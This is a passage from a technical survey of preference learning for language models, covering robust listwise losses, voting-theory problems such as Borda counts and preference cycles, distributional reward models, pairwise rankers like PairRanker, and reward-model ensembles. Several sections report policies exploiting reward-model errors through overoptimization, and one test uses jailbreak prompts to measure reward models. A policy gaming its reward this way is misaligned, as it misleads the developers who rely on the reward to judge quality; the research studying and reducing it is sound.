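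Developers can reduce the sensitivity by weakening near-certain preferences, for instance with label smoothing, but this underestimates preferences that really are strong. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest keeping strong preferences when a model only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and weakening them for general-purpose models.

### Training against the worst ranking

A developer who doesn't know how rankings go wrong can train against the worst error within some limit. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, do this for the Plackett-Luce loss. They take the prompt and the list of responses as given and treat only the ranking as uncertain. An imaginary adversary may move up to a share $\rho$ of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other rankings. The adversary does the most damage by moving all of it to the single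 ranking with the highest loss, so the robust loss is

$$L_{\text{rob}}=(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{PL}}(\text{recorded ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}L_{\text{PL}}$$

The worst ranking always runs from the lowest score to the highest, so there is no need to search all the rankings. The proof swaps two neighbours in a ranking. The Plackett-Luce loss is the sum of the logarithms of the denominators, one per choice, minus the sum of the scores, which is the same in any order. A swap changes only the denominator just after the annotator has picked the first of the two neighbours. That denominator contains the other neighbour and everything below it, so it is larger when the other neighbour has the higher score. Putting the lower-scored one first therefore raises the loss, and repeated swaps lead to the ascending order. For scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 1.16 for the correct ranking and 7.16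 for the reverse, so at $\rho=0.05$ the robust loss is 1.46.

With two responses, the robust loss is $L(\Delta)+\rho\max(\Delta,0)$. This equals label smoothing when the scores agree with the label and the ordinary loss when they don't. The method therefore shrinks the gap between the scores but doesn't correct the bias from flipped labels. For the 90% preference that appears as 74%, a $\rho$ of 0.05 lowers the fitted gap from 1.05 to 0.86.

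Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt. They corrupted the training rankings either by swapping the two adjacent responses with the closest ratings or by moving a lower response to first place. They then compared each trained model's ranking with clean held-out rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The pairwise column shows results for ordinary DPO on chosen and rejected responses.

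| Model and corrupted rankings | Pairwise DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, $\rho=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, none | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| 0.6B, neighbours swapped in 40% | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.274 |
| 0.6B, neighbours swapped in all | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| 0.6B, wrong first place in 40% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 |
| 0.6B, wrong first place in all | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| 8B, none | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
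| 8B, neighbours swapped in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| 8B, neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| 8B, wrong first place in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| 8B, wrong first place in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The robust loss beat plain Plackett-Luce in all eight noisy settings and was slightly worse on clean rankings. Most of the gains are too small to trust individually. Two of the paper's tables give different values of τ, 0.284 and 0.261, for the same setting (the small model on clean data with $\rho=0.10$). Only two gains exceed this difference of 0.023, both in settings where every ranking had the wrong item in first place. The loss is also sensitive to the choice of $\rho$, since with $\rho=0.10$ it beat plain Plackett-Luce in only one of the eight settings.

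The comparison with DPO is weaker evidence about the losses. When the wrong response is ranked first, DPO's chosen response is wrong. The other three responses are still in the correct order, but only the listwise losses use that order. A pairwise loss summed over all pairs would use it too, but Wu and colleagues did not test one.

Two robust versions of DPO, which allow for changes in the training distribution by giving more weight to pairs with a high loss, did worse than ordinary DPO in a test where the first place in every ranking was wrong. Extra weight helps when a pair has a high loss because it is difficult, but hurts when the loss is high because the label is wrong. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between low-quality data points and wrongly ordered pairs. It argues that DPO already has some robustness to low-quality data points, and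 that the degree of robustness depends on $\beta$.

Wu and colleagues also trained policies on their own responses, with a reward model ranking two or four at a time. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the dataset's chosen response in 25.0% of cases with lists of two and 23.8% with lists of four. With $\rho=0.05$, these rates rose to 27.7% and 28.9%. They conclude that the robust loss makes longer lists more useful, but most of the improvement also appears with lists of two.

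## Annotators who disagree and preferences that form cycles

Annotators may disagree because they want different things from a response, but corrections for wrong labels treat a dissenting vote as a mistake. When preferences differ, a method that fits one score per response has to combine them as well as estimate them. Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, has dealt with this problem since the eighteenth century, and it helps explain what a reward model learns from people who disagree.

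### One score for two groups

Annotators who each follow the Bradley-Terry model with different scores generally don't follow it as a group, because an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Suppose half of all annotators give responses A, B and C scores of 6, 3 and 0, while the other half score all three equally. The first half choose A over B 95% of the time and the second half 50% of the time, so A gets 73% of the votes. B gets the same share against C. If the population followed the model, A would then get 88% against C. It gets only 75%, because the first half were already almost unanimous and the second half still split evenly.

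A fit with one score per response cannot match all three pairs exactly. It puts neighbouring responses 0.71 apart and predicts shares of 67%, 67% and 80%. It ranks the responses in the right order, but no annotator has preferences of this strength.

In other populations the order changes too. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each annotator is consistent, like someone who follows the Bradley-Terry model with very wide gaps between the responses' scores.

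| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Bradley-Terry prediction | Plackett-Luce prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% | 69% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% | 78% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, yet the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first, with scores of 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. An exact logistic fit ranks responses by their total wins. A's expected wins against its two rivals total 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while B's total 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. B's lead over A is even larger with a listwise loss, as the Plackett-Luce fit gives B a weight of 0.53, A 0.32 and C 0.15. IPO's squared loss also puts B first, and the hinge loss gives A and B equal scores.

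### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result for *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a vote but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they had. With hidden context, the Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by *Borda count*, a response's average probability of beating another response. The theorem assumes unlimited votes on uniformly random pairs, a score that can be any function of the response, and a small penalty on large scores.

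The ranking can change if the pairs are not drawn at random. If the dataset has more than twice as many comparisons between A and B as between either of them and C, the Bradley-Terry fit puts A first. The ranking can also change with the question annotators are asked. If they name only their favourite, the Plackett-Luce fit ranks the responses by first choices, and A wins with 60%. Developers who decide which pairs to collect are therefore also choosing a voting rule, probably without meaning to.

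### Whether B is the wrong answer

Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet published competing answers in the 1780s. By Condorcet's standard, a response that beats every other response by a majority should win, so A should come first. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer A to B. B's lead also depends on C, a response that everybody considers worse than B, and A wins if C is removed.

The case for B is that no annotator ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. If each step down a ranking reduces people's benefit by about the same amount, B also gives the highest average benefit.

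Comparisons don't reveal how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. If 60% of annotators find A vastly better than B, and the other 40% only mildly prefer B, A has the higher average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone. Recovery is possible when the variation due to hidden context is independent and identically distributed across responses, under mild conditions on the shape of the distribution.

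Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their votes penalises this information, even though it would only briefly distract the majority and could decide whether a poorer student can afford college. With only two possible answers, majority rule and the Borda count make the same mistake. The Borda count averages each response's percentile across people's preferences, so it discounts extreme likes and dislikes. They note that this can also guard against a small group with extreme preferences.

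Annotators can also benefit from voting dishonestly under the Borda count. If just over a third of the annotators who rank A first, B second and C third claim to prefer C to B, B's expected wins fall below 1.2 and their favorite, A, wins.

Neither standard is clearly wrong. A better objection to the usual fit is that its result depends on how often each pair appears in the data, which has nothing to do with what people want.

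### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

Developers can introduce hidden context themselves. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

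Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, response $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the loss when annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$L=-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each response. A wide spread means that people judge the response by conflicting standards. In this version, differences between the responses explained 77% to 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from one kind of label, and 53% when it learned from both kinds.

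A developer can then avoid controversial responses by ranking responses by the low end of their score distributions. With a second version, which spreads probability over fixed score levels, this reduced the share of harmful choices to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label. The distributions alone did not help, since ranking by their averages gave 32.1% harmful choices.

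### When the fit overrules everyone

The Bradley-Terry fit never reverses a unanimous preference when each response has its own freely fitted score. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, the fit can contradict both unanimous and majority preferences, even if every annotator ranks all the responses. The same is true of the hinge loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

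For example, suppose each response has two features. 60% of annotators want the sum of the two to be as high as possible, while the other 40% want the first to be as low as possible and ignore the second. The groups rank responses with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of 0.27 and the second a weight of zero. Both groups would slightly prefer a response at (−0.01, 0.02) to the one at (0, 0), but the fitted model scores it lower. Ge and colleagues' proof adds near-copies like this one to the training data, where they barely change the fit.

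Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree, the loss penalises wide gaps between scores, which keeps the weights small. The comparisons that are most common or have the largest feature differences then have the most influence on how the fit uses those limited weights. More flexible score functions may not fix this. Polynomials of any fixed degree can fail too, as can small neural networks with bounded weights, although the counterexample for degree $d$ needs $d(d+1)+2$ responses. Changing the data helps more. If the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in feature space and the distance between compared responses is always the same, a linear fit respects unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions, though it can still contradict majorities.

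Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that respects both. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the responses that the features and the unanimous preferences allow there, and chooses the one that beats the most other responses by a majority. The rule assumes that the features can represent every annotator's ranking.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured the problem on real votes. For each political or social question, five people each ranked four machine-written statements. A linear Bradley-Terry fit to 500 questions reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their own linear fit, which penalises reversed majorities directly, reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. They counted reversals on the same votes used for fitting, with 768 features for 2,000 statements, so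 the comparison doesn't show which fit would do better on new statements.

### Cycles

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator ranks the responses consistently. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can match these majorities, whatever increasing function links score gaps to votes, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair.

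How often the majority's preferences form a cycle is hard to measure. Most preference datasets can't contain a cycle because they have only two responses per prompt. When each pair is judged only once, noise also creates cycles that aren't in the majority's preferences. This happened 13% of the time in the rank-breaking example. If coin tosses decided all three comparisons among three responses, they would form a cycle 25% of the time.

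*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had language models judge answers from three chatbots at a time and averaged each verdict over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent for 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, most often when the chatbots were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, not far from the rate coin tossing would give. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts left no cycles between chatbots. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2% for GPT-4o on Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot responses. Cycles therefore seem uncommon with capable judges, and part of the measured inconsistency comes from weak judgement and sensitivity to the order of presentation.

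Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, separate noise from structure by asking seven models the same questions many times. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time. If one noisy ordering explained its answers, it would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Such a cycle breaks the rule, but a model can also break it while its majority choices still form a consistent ordering.

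Chawla and colleagues also fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to people's answers to such dilemmas. The fit needed the equivalent of about 2.6 separate orderings, which is evidence that people disagree but doesn't measure how often preferences form cycles.

Theory gives little guidance on how often human preferences form cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. One version of the proof assumes that every annotator ranks the responses at random. Under that assumption, the probability of a cycle with three annotators and three responses is only 5.6%, and real annotators agree far more than they would if they ranked at random. A cycle in a long list also may not involve the responses that a policy is likely to give.

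### Preference models without a single score

A model that reads both responses and predicts $P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$ directly can represent a cycle, because its predictions for different pairs don't have to be consistent. PairRanker works this way. The drawback is that comparing $n$ responses takes up to $n(n-1)/2$ runs of the model, while a reward model takes only $n$.

The *general preference model*, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids most of this cost by giving each response a vector instead of a score. In its simplest form the vector has two numbers, $v=(a,b)$, and

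$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(a_1b_2-b_1a_2)$$

Swapping the responses changes the sign of the expression in brackets, so the two probabilities always sum to one. If every $b$ is 1, the expression is $a_1-a_2$ and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If the vectors for A, B and C have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next with a probability of 70%, so the preferences form a cycle. Vectors with more dimensions can represent several such cycles at once.

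A more accurate preference model doesn't determine which response is best. For the 60/40 population, it would learn the shares of 60%, 60% and 100% exactly, but a policy trained to beat a randomly chosen response would still answer B.

*Nash learning from human feedback* uses a different objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'\mid x)$$

The policy $\pi$ plays against the rival $\pi'$ that does best against it. At the solution, a Nash equilibrium, the policy wins at least 50% of comparisons with any other policy. If one response beats every other response by a majority, the policy always gives that response, so it answers A for the 60/40 population. If the majorities form a cycle, it randomises. For example, if 55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A, the Nash policy gives A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time, and no fixed response beats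 this mixture. Hollender and Kraiczy note that the same solution has been known in voting theory since the 1980s as a *maximal lottery*.

This guarantee does little for minorities. For the 60/40 population, the Nash policy always gives 40% of people the response they like least. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* finds that letting users choose from several samples may not help, because the samples can all be the same. It proposes a game with $k+1$ players, in which each player's response competes against the responses of all the others. If users choose from $k$ samples of the resulting policy, they prefer their choice to a single response from any other policy at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time, or 67% for two samples. No method can guarantee more in general.

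### Mixtures of Plackett-Luce models

A developer can also keep the groups apart. A mixture of $k$ Plackett-Luce models assumes that a share $\alpha_c$ of rankings comes from group $c$, which has its own scores:

$$P(\text{ranking}\mid x)=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\alpha_c\,P_c(\text{ranking}\mid x)$$

The data rarely show which group each annotator belongs to, so this has to be inferred when the model is fitted. Pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to do so. If half of all annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if nobody had a preference. Complete rankings distinguish the two cases, because B always comes second when the annotators are divided this way.

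Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, adapt a theorem that generalizes this. When annotators rank a fixed list of $m$ responses and $m\le 2k-1$, some different mixtures of $k$ groups produce the same distribution of rankings, so more data can't tell them apart. Two groups therefore need lists of at least four responses, and four groups need at least eight. It may still be possible to recover some mixtures from pairs, since overlapping comparisons of many items can provide the missing information. Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four groups from simulated pairs.

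Li and colleagues tested the limit with responses made of $k$ numbers, where each group ranks responses by a different number. With three groups, a small language model trained only on pairs assigned rankings to groups hardly better than chance, even after 100,000 rankings. A single pair gives little information about who judged it, but a model given each group's rule would still assign about 58% of pairs correctly. With longer lists, the trained model identified the groups.

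To lengthen short rankings in real data, MoPLEx generates extra responses with the base model and places them, unordered, below the ones that annotators ranked. It then alternates between estimating the probability that each ranking came from each group and retraining each group's model on the rankings, weighted by those probabilities. To save computation, it runs the model in full on only a few responses per list and uses their gradients to estimate the other scores. In one test, this halved running time and cut memory use to a third.

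Li and colleagues prove that adding at least $k$ responses makes the mixture identifiable, but the proof relies on rankings in which annotators put some of the added responses first. MoPLEx instead puts the added responses at the bottom for every group, without anyone judging them. The added responses therefore provide no information about how the groups differ, and any benefit probably comes from giving the model more examples of poor responses.

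MoPLEx still does much better than earlier methods. On UltraFeedback, where the four "groups" are rating criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, it assigned 70.9% of test rankings to the right group. Three mixtures of Bradley-Terry models assigned about 27% correctly, and guessing would give 25%. MoPLEx ordered 75.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 58% to 61% for those mixtures. Its accuracy on pairs fell to 70.7% without the added responses and to 65.5% with a single Plackett-Luce model instead of a mixture. Even the single model beat the Bradley-Terry mixtures, so separating the groups accounts for only part of the improvement.

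The second test used pairs judged from the viewpoints of 12 demographic profiles. MoPLEx found the right profile for 57.1% of them, compared with 18% to 20% for the earlier mixtures. A pair has only two possible outcomes, so with 12 equally common groups, a verdict alone can identify the right one at most 2 times in 12, or 17%. A much higher score has to come from differences in the prompts or responses that each group judged, and other datasets might not have those differences. A developer who uses such a mixture also has to work out which group a new user belongs to, or go back to combining the groups' scores with a voting rule.

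## Pairwise rankers and ensembles of reward models

Voting rules can also combine model outputs into a single ranking. These outputs may be one model's comparisons of many pairs of responses, or the scores that several reward models each give to every response.

### Reading two responses together

A reward model scores each response on its own. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argue in *LLM-BLENDER* that this makes it hard to distinguish responses of similar quality, since even people struggle to judge an answer with nothing to compare it to. Their system, LLM-Blender, sends each prompt to 11 open-source chatbots, ranks the 11 responses, and uses another language model to merge the top three into a new answer. They built it because no chatbot was best on every prompt. Vicuna, the most frequent winner, gave the best response to only 21% of prompts.

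The ranking part, PairRanker, is a language model with 400 million parameters. It takes the prompt and two responses as one sequence, so its attention layers can compare the two texts directly. It gives each response a score, and the difference between the scores measures its confidence that one response is better. These scores apply only to that pair, so the same response can get a different score when it is paired with another one.

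PairRanker learned from an automatic metric, BARTScore, instead of human preferences. Each of the 100,000 training prompts had a reference answer, and the response in each pair that BARTScore rated as more similar to it counted as the winner. Five pairs per prompt were enough for good results. ChatGPT or GPT-4 had written about 93% of the reference answers in the dataset, so PairRanker mostly learned to recognise answers that resemble theirs.

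### From a matrix of comparisons to a ranking

Comparing 11 responses in every pairing and both orders takes 11 × 10 = 110 runs of PairRanker, while a reward model needs 11. The results fill a matrix with one row and one column per response. Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of turning it into a decision:

- *Summed logits* adds up a response's confidence values against all the others.
- *Number of wins* counts how many comparisons a response wins and ignores the margins.
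- *A bubble-sort pass* goes through the responses once in random order, keeping the winner of each comparison to face the next response. This takes 10 comparisons, or 20 runs if PairRanker reads each pair in both orders.

If every confidence value were the difference between two fixed scores, all three methods would choose the same response. They can differ when no single set of scores fits the matrix. Suppose the confidence is 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 3 for B over C. A wins both of its comparisons, so counting wins and the bubble-sort pass both choose A. The summed logits are 0.4 for A, 2.8 for B and −3.2 for C, so summing chooses B. This resembles the conflict between Condorcet's standard and the Borda count. If three responses form a cycle, the bubble-sort pass always chooses the one that comes last in the random order.

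The choice of method mattered little in practice. On a test of news summaries, reranking with summed logits raised a word-overlap score from 44.56 to 47.39, while counting wins and the bubble-sort pass both raised it to 47.29. Jiang and colleagues call summed logits much better than counting wins, but these figures don't support that. On a sentence-writing task, the bubble-sort pass scored slightly higher than the other methods on one of the two metrics. It also takes less computation, so it seems good enough when a developer needs only the best response.

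### Gains over separate scores

To test the system on chatbot responses, Jiang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare all the responses for each of 5,000 prompts, then ranked them by number of wins. The earlier rankers SimCLS and SummaReranker score each response separately.

| Source of the answer | Average rank (lower is better) | At least as good as Vicuna's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A random chatbot | 6.14 | 38% |
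| Always OpenAssistant, the best chatbot on average | 3.90 | 63% |
| SummaReranker's choice | 3.66 | 56% |
| SimCLS's choice | 3.50 | 52% |
| PairRanker's choice | 3.20 | 55% |
| PairRanker's top three, merged | 3.01 | 71% |

PairRanker had the best average rank of the three rankers, and its full rankings agreed most closely with ChatGPT's. However, as the last column shows, its choices matched or beat Vicuna's answers less often than OpenAssistant's answers did. The rate exceeded OpenAssistant's only when the top three responses were merged.

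The table doesn't show how much reading two responses together helps, because the three rankers also differ in architecture and training loss. A cleaner test would be to train a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size on the same pairs. Zhao and colleagues came closer to this by comparing two equally large models, and found that reading both summaries together was only slightly more accurate. ChatGPT is also a questionable judge here, since it had written most of the reference answers and saw them while judging. All these results date from 2023, and the chatbots in the test are far weaker than current ones.

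### Order bias

A model that reads two responses in sequence may favour one because of its position. Suppose PairRanker's unbiased confidence in A over B is 0.3, but it adds 0.5 to whichever response comes first. With A first, its confidence in A is 0.8. With B first, its confidence in B is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so B wins. Subtracting the second value from the first and halving the result gives (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.3, because the bias cancels.

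The bias cancels exactly only if it is constant on the logit scale. Averaging probabilities instead of logits leaves a small error. If the unbiased confidence is 1 and the bias is still 0.5, the two orders give A an 82% and a 62% chance of being better, with an average of 72% instead of the correct 73%. If the model outputs only a winner, the two orders produce different winners whenever the bias is larger than the unbiased confidence, and the developer has to treat the pair as a tie. Swapping the order also doesn't remove biases that depend on the text itself, such as a preference for long answers.

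PairRanker was trained with the responses in random order, and afterwards it picked the same response in both orders more than 90% of the time. Summing the logits from both orders also removes a constant order bias from the remaining cases.

### Labelling responses for training

A ranker can also produce training data. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, the ranker compares them, and developers train the policy on the results, then repeat the process. PairRM, a small released version of the ranker, became popular for this because it takes little compute to run.

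*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) reports results for three rounds of DPO with PairRM's labels. The length-controlled win rates after each round were 20.5%, 22.1% and 22.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge to compare the policy's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on a set of test prompts. Another method, which trains its own Bradley-Terry model to label the responses, reached 20.1%, 22.0% and 22.0%. Reading both responses together brought no clear advantage here, although the two labellers were also trained on different data.

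Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use PairRM's estimated probabilities instead of choosing a winner and a loser. For each response, they estimate its average probability $\hat P$ of beating a response from the current policy $\pi_t$. They then train the next policy $\pi$ to satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\approx\eta\Big(\hat P-\tfrac12\Big)$$

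where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A response with a 70% chance of winning should gain $0.2\eta$ in log-probability, and one with a 30% chance should lose as much. Each response thus has its own target, while DPO constrains only the difference between two responses. In theory, repeating this step leads towards a Nash policy, so the method doesn't need preferences to be free of cycles.

This method used 60,000 prompts and no human labels or GPT-4 answers. It raised the length-controlled win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by more than 11 points, to 28.5%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 38.8%. Wu and colleagues also observe that repeated rounds of DPO or IPO with PairRM tended to make policies worse on other benchmarks, which suggests those policies had begun to exploit PairRM's errors.

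Developers have also used PairRM to evaluate policies. Chen and colleagues used it instead of GPT-4 to judge summaries, after checking that the two gave similar win rates. *S-SPPO* (2026) uses PairRM to score each of five responses by its average result against all five, and then to choose the best version of the policy after each round. Using PairRM for both is risky, because if it overrates some kind of answer, training will make the policy produce more of those answers and selection will favour them too.

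### Rankers that read the whole list

Reading a whole list of responses at once might help a reward model more than comparing two side by side. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a Ranking Reward Model that reads four responses together and predicts their order by classifying among the 24 possible orders. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct order, so it penalises swapping two neighbours as much as reversing the list. Eight responses would have 40,320 possible orders, which is probably one reason to keep the lists short.

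To choose among 16 responses, the model ranks four groups of four and then ranks the four winners. This takes five runs, each of which processes four responses. A reward model needs 16 runs, and a pairwise ranker that compares every pair in both orders needs 240.

Niu and colleagues designed the model for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. One extreme score can distort this average. If four responses score 10, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 2.9, so training makes the second-best response less likely. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 gives the second-best response an above-average reward, but the rewards no longer show that the first was far better.

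On maths problems, a program can check the answers, but if the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Late in training, fewer than 40% of groups had both correct and wrong responses. The method therefore adds a small bonus based on rank to the reward for a correct answer.

| Training signal | Maths, 1.5B policy | Maths, 8B policy |
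|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 53.4 | 62.9 |
| Correctness plus a bonus for rank | 55.4 | 65.9 |
| Rewards based on rank alone | 55.5 | 64.1 |

Little of this gain seems to come from the ranker's assessment of quality. In a separate test on four maths benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3 and the Ranking Reward Model 38.0. A version that put correct answers above wrong ones but otherwise ordered responses at random reached 37.5, which is most of the improvement. The advantage also depended on group size. With eight responses per prompt, the ranking method averaged 55.3 against GRPO's 54.3, but with 16 both averaged 55.4, probably because larger groups are less often all correct or all wrong.

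The results for writing are more impressive. On WritingBench, where another model grades the texts, policies trained with two ordinary reward models scored 72.9 and 73.1. Converting those models' scores to ranks raised the results to 73.6 and 74.7, and the Ranking Reward Model reached 81.3. Using ranks alone added at most 1.6 points. The remaining 6.6-point gain could come from reading the responses together or from different training data, because Niu and colleagues used existing reward models without retraining them on the paper's rankings.

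Splitting a larger group of responses into lists of four creates another problem, because ranks from separate lists are not comparable. If eight responses are split into two lists and one list contains much better responses, its second-placed response may be better than the other list's winner but still get a lower rank. A reward model avoids this problem by scoring all the responses to a prompt on one scale.

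### Combining the scores of several reward models

A policy trained against a reward model tends to produce responses that the model scores too highly. The responses improve at first, but later their true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, an effect called *overoptimization*. If several reward models make different errors, they are less likely to all overrate the same response, so a developer can train an ensemble and combine its scores.

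Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of one response:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The minimum uses only the lowest score from any model, and the variance-penalised score subtracts points when the models' scores differ. A fourth option is to average the ranks that the models give each response.

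The minimum and the variance penalty both require the models' scores to be on the same scale, but a Bradley-Terry fit determines scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose model 1 scores A at 2 and B at 1, while model 2 scores A at 0 and B at 3. Adding 5 to both of model 2's scores changes none of its predictions. The table shows how this shift affects the ensemble, with $\lambda=0.5$.

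| Rule | Original scores of A and B | Choice | Scores after adding 5 to model 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 and 2 | B | 3.5 and 4.5 | B |
| Minimum | 0 and 1 | B | 2 and 1 | A |
| Variance-penalised | 0.5 and 1.5 | B | 2.4 and −1.6 | A |
| Average rank | 1.5 and 1.5 | tie | 1.5 and 1.5 | tie |

After the shift, model 1's score is always lower, so model 2 has no effect on the minimum. The variance penalty counts the shift as disagreement. The mean still puts the responses in the same order because the constant raises both equally. Average ranks don't change either, but they leave out the size of the score differences, even though model 2 scores B higher by 3 points and model 1 scores A higher by only 1.

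Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set the constants during training. They add a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the sum towards zero without changing the best-fitting gap between the scores. In the example, model 1's scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and model 2's become −1.5 and 1.5, whether or not someone has added 5. B then has the higher minimum score in both cases.

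Differences in scale are a separate problem and affect the mean as well. If model 1 is overconfident and its scores are ten times as large, A's mean rises to 10 and B's to only 6.5, so A wins. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, recommend calibrating the models against a common target on separate data before adding their scores. They also note that adjusting each model's overall average doesn't remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt, and that converting scores to ranks doesn't by itself justify adding them.

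### Effects on overoptimization

To measure overoptimization, Coste and colleagues treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true quality of each response. They trained much smaller reward models on labels from the large one, in ensembles of five that differed only in their random seeds, and in some tests they flipped 25% of the labels. They then optimized responses against the small models and scored the results with the large one.

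For best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three ensemble methods beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance-penalised score showed no overoptimization. The mean showed some with noisy labels, because one model that greatly overrates a response can raise the average.

For PPO, those two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a KL penalty to eliminate it. A penalty of 0.01 was enough and didn't noticeably reduce quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which constrained the policy and made its responses worse. Going from three to four models improved results noticeably, while adding a fifth helped little.

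This simulation favours ensembles because the small models' errors come from limited data, limited capacity and random flips, and such errors tend to differ between models. Real annotators can also share a bias, such as a liking for confident answers, which every model trained on their labels will learn. The simulation can't include such a bias, because the large model's preferences count as the truth.

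Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

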